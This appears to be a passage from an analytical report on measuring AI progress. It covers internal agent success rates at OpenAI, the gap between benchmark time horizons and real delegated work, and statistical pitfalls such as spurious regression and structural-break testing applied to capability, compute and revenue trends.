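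OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing inference code, and agents' success rates stayed at 79 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second. If monitoring rose from none of the delegated tasks to 39 per cent of them, overall success would rise from 25 to 46 per cent even though the agents had not improved.

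There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI's September report found that agents' work had grown in every category since January, notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task at which agents succeed most often. However, the report measured growth in tokens and did not separate tasks by length, so the mix among two-to-four-hour tasks may have changed less.

Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this change, but tasks of the same length can still become harder.

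A third possible bias comes from how closely people supervise the agents. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. By October, over two-thirds of researchers were running four or more agents at once at their daily peak, which leaves less time to supervise each one. Some interventions were presumably unnecessary, so when a busy researcher skips one, a success that would have counted as assisted can count as unaided.

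These biases make it hard to say how much of the rise comes from better agents. Better agents probably account for a good part of it, because success more than doubled in the longer band and exactly doubled in the shorter one, and benchmark results also improved.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It doesn't measure how often Claude fails at a task of a given length.

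### Naam's thirtyfold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam makes the most specific claim about the size of the gap. He compares benchmark-based time horizons with the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside AI companies. His benchmark figures rely on a rule of thumb that METR's 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His figures for real work come from OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

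| Company | 80% horizon in real work | Benchmark-based estimate divided by real horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 |

The ratios imply benchmark-based horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, but these are projections from index scores, not results from METR's tasks. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam mentions is 4 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Dividing that by 16 minutes gives a ratio of 15. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different companies and dates, but it suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the projection.

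Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and because the software tools that agents use can fail. Excluding unsolvable tasks and tool failures makes sense when measuring an agent's ability, but excluding ambiguous tasks is harder to justify because ambiguity is one of the main ways real work differs from a benchmark. Leaving them out makes the agents look better and the gap look smaller than it is in practice.

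Such adjustments matter more at 80% success than at 50%. One can estimate their effect by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's October rates, treating the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. If one task in ten was impossible, excluding those tasks would nearly double the fitted 80% horizon but lengthen the 50% horizon by only about a third. Neither change comes close to closing a 33-fold gap. Naam also reports that the uncertainty in his adjustments hardly affects his conclusions.

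#### Faster experts and harder tasks

Part of the gap may come from differences in how human time is measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* timed skilled people who were new to the task, so an OpenAI researcher who knows the code could finish the same job much faster. Naam acknowledges this and puts the difference at up to tenfold. If a job takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes and would take one of METR's testers 160 minutes, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold.

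This reply works only if OpenAI's estimates of task length are based on how long its own experts would take. The September report defines the length as the time "a human would take", without specifying how well that person knows the project. If the classifier estimated the time for an ordinary skilled programmer, the correction would be much smaller.

Researchers may also keep easy tasks for themselves and give agents those that are unusually hard for their length. On the October curve, a 3.3-fold difference in task length corresponds to about 16 percentage points of success. This choice of tasks would therefore explain the rest of the gap if agents that succeed at 80 per cent of typical tasks succeeded at only 64 per cent of those researchers gave them. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the growing use of agents for monitoring suggests that researchers also give them plenty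 of easy work.

If both corrections apply in full, differences in how the two sides measure and select tasks could explain most or all of Naam's gap. He still seems right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of task a company can confidently delegate. A manager who delegates nine-hour jobs because a model has a nine-hour horizon will be disappointed, whether the cause is missing context, vague instructions or a weak model.

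#### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay real-world progress by about 18 months, or about five doublings at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update. He finds that from June to October OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. It fell even further behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. He calculates that the scenario's original version overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold.

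The published rates for March and October allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula separately to each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows 3.8-fold in seven months. The gap at 50% success would then have widened by a factor of about 1.5. The gap at 80% would have widened by a factor of three if METR's 80% horizon grew as fast as its 50% horizon, so Naam's claim is much stronger at the success rate he chose. The results at the two success rates differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the fitted curve shallower.

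The 80% figures are fragile, however, because the formula extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If agents had completed 11 per cent of the longer tasks in March instead of 13 per cent, the March 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, and the table would show a decline. A different mix of tasks could easily change a completion rate by two percentage points.

Naam's own comparison is based on OpenAI's more detailed monthly data, but it covers only four months. METR's trend predicts little more than a doubling in that time. One slow spell, or a few months in which researchers delegated harder work, could produce the same result. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening. The data so far are consistent with a widening gap, but establishing one will take a longer series from more than one company.

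### Judgement and new ideas

Benchmarks may overstate real ability mainly because they leave out vague goals and matters of judgement. If so, models should do worse on tests that include these. In METR's November update, models did poorly at designing AI evaluations and grading philosophical arguments, which fits this explanation, but two tasks can't show how quickly such abilities are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much as mathematics and programming.

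But agents can also struggle when the goal is clear. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, had a model estimate the effort behind each step, and concluded that people spend roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1 per cent gain in speed.

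The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate of progress per dollar, that budget would yield an improvement of about 4 per cent. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. A program can check the contest's exact score, so unclear goals can't explain the agents' difficulty. Other contestants had already found the easier improvements, and further progress required new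 ideas. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were unoriginal.

OpenAI's researchers give a similar account of their own work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that they credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are recollections from a small number of interviews.

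### From agent use to finished work

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the agents' low success rates. In October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

These figures measure activity, which can grow faster than results. EconoTimes notes that spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because agents behave differently. OpenAI's index of its models' progress shows no speed-up close to elevenfold.

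Other evidence suggests that the agents are still useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

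Changes in behaviour are more convincing. Several OpenAI teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical support channel declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

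People may use an agent heavily even if it often fails, as long as a failed attempt wastes little of their time. Suppose an agent succeeds at 35 per cent of six-hour tasks, and a researcher spends half an hour describing each task and checking the result. Delegating saves the researcher an average of 2.1 hours of work per task, or 1.6 hours after subtracting the time spent describing and checking. If describing and checking took more than 2.1 hours, the researcher would do better to work alone. An agent's value therefore depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how easily people can recognise them.

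Errors in AI work are often hard to recognise. TechRadar reports that work that agents appear to have finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct, and researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained of "AI slop". Even in mathematics, where mistakes should be easier to find, checking continues after publication. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

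The gap also appears between code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). With a 180 per cent rise, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into larger or better releases, which a count of releases would miss. But downloads did not rise correspondingly, so there is little sign that users wanted the additional software or noticed an improvement.

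## How capability, inputs and revenue move together

AI test scores, training compute, spending and revenue have all grown quickly since about 2020, so almost any two of them correlate strongly. These correlations are weak evidence that one drives another, because any two series that rise over the same years will correlate.

Economists call this problem spurious regression. They knew of it by 1926, according to Whelan's *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, but Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed how severe it is. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series where each value equals the previous one plus a random step. They fitted a straight line to predict one walk from the other and applied the standard test for a relationship, which should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With 50 values in each series, it gave one about three-quarters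 of the time. When they used five unrelated walks to predict a sixth, the rate rose to 96 per cent, and the average R², the share of variation that the fitted relationship accounts for, was 0.59.

The test fails because it treats every value as new information. In a smooth series, each value mostly repeats the one before, so 50 values contain much less information than 50 independent measurements. A longer series makes the problem worse, as Giles (2015) notes in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*.

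The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Here is a made-up example:

| Year | Best AI score | Change | Cafés in a town | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 103 | +3 | 13 | +3 |
| 2 | 104 | +1 | 16 | +3 |
| 3 | 107 | +3 | 17 | +1 |
| 4 | 108 | +1 | 18 | +1 |

The correlation between the AI scores and the number of cafés is 0.96, but the correlation between their yearly changes is zero, because the town gained no more cafés in years of fast AI progress than in slow ones. Granger and Newbold describe a real case in which another economist tried to explain British consumption between 1947 and 1962 using the money supply and certain kinds of spending. The adjusted R² was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes.

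Granger and Newbold didn't think that using changes instead of levels would always solve the problem, and suggested fitting both and interpreting the results together. Changes are often small compared with the errors in measuring them, and using them alone can hide a genuine long-run link. Two non-stationary series have such a link if they are cointegrated, which means some fixed combination of them is stationary. For example, the prices of gold in London and New York both wander, but the difference between them stays small.

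Most AI series are too short for formal tests of cointegration. Researchers can instead remove the effect of release date, compare models released together, or check whether two series speed up at the same time.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

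To summarise this pattern, researchers look for a common factor, one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in many scores. One method is to find the first principal component, the weighted average of scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 models from 21 families. The first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three captured about 97 per cent.

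Later studies of newer models found similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79 per cent across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. The two results are not fully independent, because both use scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, perhaps because its benchmarks cover a wider range of skills, including vision and computer use.

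The common factor could partly reflect the models' ages. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models so far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test. A sample of old and new models can therefore show a strong common factor even if developers improved each skill separately.

Zhu tested this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. The main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction. The 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The main factor was still the largest, so release date doesn't seem to explain all of it. Removing release date also removes some real progress, since newer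 models are better partly because developers have learned how to build them.

#### Uneven skills

The variation that the main factor doesn't explain is partly noise and partly real differences in skill. Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its data. Models score highly on it if they are good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and mathematics. The top five models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their index. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

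Zhu predicted AI models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, using only their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and a three-factor statistical model accounted for 81 per cent. This small gain reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. One number therefore summarises an AI model well, but the relevant benchmark still gives useful information to a buyer who needs a particular skill.

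Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that do many things. The scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven skills as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

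If one general ability drives performance on all tasks, forecasters can expect progress in coding to bring progress in, say, legal work. If developers instead pay for each skill separately, the correlation between skills could weaken as soon as developers concentrate on fewer skills.

### The index and the time horizon

When Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the same ratio as in Naam's rule of thumb for the 80% horizon. If a model with an index of I₀ has a horizon of h₀, the predicted horizon of a model with an index of I is

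h = h₀ × 2^((I − I₀)/5).

A frontier rise of 15 points a year therefore amounts to three doublings, or one every four months. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, a doubling takes 4.3 months.

The ratio is consistent with Ho and colleagues' 0.19 units per doubling. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150. On that scale, 0.19 units is 4.5 or 5.5 points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses.

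Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to a random 60 per cent of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. The R² between the index and the logarithm of the horizon was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. However, a random split puts old and new models in both groups, so a shared upward trend would produce good results in both. Predicting the horizons of models released later would be a harder test.

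A doubling time of four months is close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update, but the two figures are not independent, because the five-point ratio and Ho and colleagues' conversion were both fitted to METR's horizons. If those horizons had doubled every eight months while the index rose by 15 points a year, the ratio would have been ten points per doubling, and the same calculation would have given eight months. The calculation adds information only if the index is measured on later models than those used to fit the ratio.

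Changes in growth rates are better evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the index rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizon by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI considers the two accelerations consistent, though they differ in size and are six months apart. The choice of tests could also explain both accelerations. Epoch AI notes that both measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training. Growth did not speed up in an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, but that index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

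The conversion is less reliable beyond the range of the original data. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based it on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. The models behind the original five-point ratio had horizons of a few hours at most, so his estimate depends on the ratio staying the same for several more doublings.

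### Compute and capability

Comparing models within a family gives better evidence that compute matters than comparing trends in compute and capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for example, came out together and share most of their algorithms and data, but differ greatly in training compute. A general trend over time can't explain why the larger ones do better.

Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family they examined, the main component of the scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. Ho and colleagues' estimates for three Llama families imply that ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39 units, or roughly two doublings of the time horizon. The range across the families is about 1.5 to 2.5 doublings.

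Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, directly tested the relationship between training compute and time horizon. They used models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training compute spans about four orders of magnitude. A single slope fitted all the combinations of family and benchmark well, with an R² of 0.906, which rose to 0.949 after they adjusted for some models having an inefficient ratio of size to training data. However, they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the line seemed to flatten for the largest models.

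#### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues also wanted to know how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If this relationship is a power law with exponent γ, growth rates (written g) obey

g_Y = γ × (g_A + g_C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues write

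dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run g_A = (λ/β) × g_E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, which grows at rate g, then

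g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate. If both grew fourfold a year and compute growth then slowed to twofold, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from six months to a year.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon would then reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend, because more of its remaining growth falls in the slow period.

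The forecast assumes that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research speed up their own improvement without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. They show that adding human researchers to the model doesn't change the result if the number of researchers grows about as fast as compute, but AI systems doing research could multiply much faster.

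The historical evidence for strict proportionality is also weak. Whitfill and colleagues start from two series that each grew at a constant rate, so the ratio of the growth rates would be constant whether or not one series caused the other. The best test would be a period when one growth rate changed. The horizon doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. Under the formula, this requires compute growth to rise from fivefold a year to about 17-fold, but published figures for training compute show no such jump. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, but more likely, reasoning training changed how much ability developers get from their compute. Slower compute growth would probably slow progress, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the formula suggests.

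### Revenue and capability

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reported in August 2026 that the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. As a formula,

revenue = R₀ × 10^((I − I₀)/15),

where R₀ is the revenue at an index of I₀. The AI Futures Project uses this to forecast revenue from expected capability, so that a slowdown in building data centres, for example, would also reduce the revenue forecast.

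The index rises by about 15 points a year, so the rule is almost the same as saying that revenue grows tenfold a year. It has the same weakness as the five-point ratio for time horizons. Over this period, revenue would also have grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in any unrelated index that rose at the same rate.

A rough check on the latest year supports the rule. GPT-5 scored 150 points in August 2025, and the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 a year later. Under the rule, that 11-point gain implies 5.4-fold growth in revenue. Among the developers covered earlier, the highest quarterly revenue rose fivefold, from OpenAI's $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to Anthropic's $17 billion a year later. But the AI Futures Project had already seen much of that growth when it stated the rule, and the match depends on comparing two different companies. Over the same period, OpenAI's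 revenue rose almost threefold and Anthropic's more than twelvefold.

The frontier index tracks revenue less closely over shorter periods. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth swung widely without comparable swings in the index, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026 although the company released a new model in November. Some delay is expected because customers need time to adopt a better model, but the index can't predict revenue from one quarter to the next.

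Causation also runs both ways, because revenue pays for the compute that produces better models. The AI Futures Project adds that revenue depends on profit margins and how much compute companies use to serve customers, and that the relationship may not be exponential even if these stay fixed. It expects growth to slow, and its median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year, not tenfold.

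### How far other models trail the leader

Open-weight models improve along with the best closed models, but lag them by a few months. An early Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months, or about seven ECI points. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, or eight points. The gap has stayed about the same while both series rose, as one would expect if they were cointegrated, but two averages are too few to establish that they are.

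The lag in months and the gap in points don't seem to match, since a frontier that rises 14 points a year takes almost seven months to gain eight. One possible reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until May, when a new one scores 158, and an open-weight model reaches 151 in September. Closed models first passed 151 in May, so the lag is four months, but the gap is still seven points. Open-weight models can therefore be only a few months behind and still be considerably less capable.

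The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

*How far behind are open models?* describes two problems with estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The first model to pass a given score probably had some luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to get lucky, which makes the measured lag too long. It can also be unclear which date a lag belongs to. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, which could describe the gap when o1-preview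 came out or the gap when R1 caught up. The lag behind today's best model will be known only when an open-weight model matches it.

The lead among closed models also changes often. Epoch AI's list of record holders begins with these reasoning models:

| Model | Company | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
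| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

New records came about ten weeks apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 days to 15 weeks. The lead changed companies with only two of the three new records. The uncertainty intervals for the last three models overlap with those of neighbouring models, so some of these changes in the lead may be due to chance. A company's lead is usually too short and too small to show that its methods are better.

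### Ranking the evidence

From strongest to weakest, the evidence for these five relationships ranks as follows:

1. **Benchmarks share a large common factor.** Studies with different models and methods all find it, and it persists after an adjustment for release date. Its cause is still unknown.
2. **More training compute raises capability.** Comparisons within model families support this without relying on a trend over time. The claim that halving compute growth would halve progress is much weaker.
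3. **Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, not years.** Several measures agree on this, although the lag varies from about three months to seven. The turnover of the lead is less certain, because many records fall within the margin of error.
4. **Five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon.** This describes the models METR had measured by late 2025 fairly well, but the two measures test similar skills, and few later models have reliable scores on both.
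5. **Revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points.** The rule summarises a few years of growth at a few companies, and it fails for individual companies and over short periods.

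## Non-stationary series and the dating of turning points

Two AI series that change course at the same time give better evidence of a link than two series that merely rise together. But this evidence requires showing that each series did change course, and when. Short series often seem to turn when the underlying process has not changed, and how often this happens depends on how random variation enters the series.

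### Fixed trends and random walks

A series is stationary if its average and spread stay the same over time, and if the relation between two values depends only on how far apart in time they are. For example, the difference between each day's temperature and the norm for that date is roughly stationary. Measures of AI capability are not stationary, because they rise. They could rise in two different ways.

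One possibility is a fixed trend with noise around it:

x(t) = a + b × t + e(t),

where b is the growth per period and e(t) is a chance error that averages zero. Subtracting the trend leaves the noise, which is stationary. The other possibility is a random walk with drift, which adds a steady gain b to each random step:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + b + e(t).

Here subtracting a straight line doesn't help, but the changes from one period to the next are stationary.

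When a new model scores three points more than expected, the forecast for next year stays the same if the series follows a fixed trend, but every later forecast rises by three points if it follows a random walk. Because errors accumulate in a random walk, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the time ahead.

Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). Their scores typically lie about 1.2 points from a straight line that rises 14 points a year. If the scores instead follow a random walk, the gains between records imply that a one-year forecast will typically miss by 4.6 points. The table gives the resulting 90 per cent forecast ranges, ignoring any error in the estimated growth rate.

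| Time ahead | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | ±1.9 points | ±5.4 points |
| 1 year | ±1.9 points | ±7.6 points |
| 4 years | ±1.9 points | ±15 points |

Fifteen points is about a year's progress, so a four-year forecast from the random walk could easily be a year too early or too late. In its own forecast, Epoch AI assumes a straight line but allows for errors in the scores and the slope. Its 90 per cent range for 1 January 2027 is 166 to 176 points.

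The records look more like scatter around a trend than a pure random walk. In a random walk, a gain that is large for the time it took should be followed by another large one in about half of cases. These 13 records give 12 gains, and large and small gains alternated in nine of the 11 consecutive pairs. Scatter around a trend produces this pattern because the gain after an unusually high score tends to be small. But a random walk measured with error would also produce it, and 12 gains are too few to distinguish the two.

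A random walk has fast and slow stretches by chance, and an analyst may mistake the start of one for a turning point. The econometrician Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the opposite mistake is also possible, because the standard tests can misclassify a steady trend with a single break as a random walk.

### Testing for a break

A structural break is a date at which the process behind a series changes. The change can be a step, which moves the level once, or a change of slope, which alters the growth rate. If an index has been rising ten points a year, a step of five points puts it five points above the old trend permanently. A rise in the slope to 15 points a year also puts it five points above the old trend after one year, but 20 points above it after four. The two are therefore hard to tell apart one year after the break.

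The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared errors:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)].

S is the sum for the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two parts, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each line (two here). Separate lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. With 20 observations and no break, F exceeds 3.6 about one time in 20.

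The usual 5 per cent threshold for the F statistic in a test for a turning point is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data, for example because a new training method came out then. Trying many dates and reporting the best one raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still far above 5 per cent. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out thresholds for the largest F across all dates in the middle of a series. In long series, the threshold for a change in one coefficient rises from about 4 to about 9.

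In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. It then tests whether one break fits significantly better than none, two better than one, and so on. The analyst sets a minimum length for each segment, often 15 per cent of the observations.

### Why AI series strain these tests

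Economists usually apply these tests to long series with regular observations, but only 18 models led the ECI between GPT-4's release and June 2026. A segment containing 15 per cent of them would have fewer than three models, too few to fit a line and estimate its error. The Bai–Perron method therefore has little chance of finding two breaks close together, such as one in 2024 and another in October 2025, a date some analysts have proposed.

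Companies also choose when to release models, and Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress if one carries each record forward until the next. Suppose developers' best models improve steadily by 12 points a year. With a release every six months, the best public model is on average three points behind the best internal one. With monthly releases, it is on average half a point behind. If companies switch from the first schedule to the second within a year, the public series gains about 14.5 points that year instead of 12, although research has not sped up.

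The pace of releases has changed greatly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, while the next 17 models to take the lead held it for a median of about seven weeks. To check whether release timing drove its results, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with scores interpolated between records, and again with only the main numbered models of three companies, and its broad conclusions held.

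Revisions to a measure can create false breaks as well. On METR's original task suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes, which implies a doubling every 6.2 months. Lee's figures for the same models, published after METR enlarged the suite, are 4 minutes and 3 hours, which imply a doubling every 5.3 months. A series that joins old figures for early models to new figures for later ones may show a speed-up that comes partly from the change of tasks.

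In March 2026 METR made a further correction, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A researcher who combined earlier models from the January table with later models from the corrected one could find a drop of about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. The correction is too small to explain the whole speed-up since 2023, but it could easily mislead someone looking for a small change in the latest data.

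Refitting the ECI can change which model holds the record. In one edition, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5, at 161.3 points to 161.0, but a later edition had Claude Fable 5 ahead, at 162.5 to 161.7.

### Training compute around 2010

The clearest break in the AI record is in training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) compiled estimates for 123 notable systems. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. After the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, training compute doubled about every six months.

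Over ten years, a doubling time of 20 months gives 64-fold growth, while a doubling time of six months gives about a million-fold. The gap is so large that tenfold errors in individual estimates hardly matter for telling the two trends apart. The exact date when the faster trend began is much less certain. After one year on the faster trend, compute is only 2.6 times what the old trend would have given, and projects in the same year often differ by more than that. Few of the systems are from before 2010, which makes the start even harder to date.

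Sevilla and colleagues also describe a step increase in late 2015, when companies began to build large-scale models that used ten to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. This affected only one group of systems, so the number of breaks an analyst finds depends on which systems the series includes.

### The capabilities index in 2024

The evidence for a break in the ECI is weaker. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the join, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. This is the source of the claim that progress became about 90 per cent faster.

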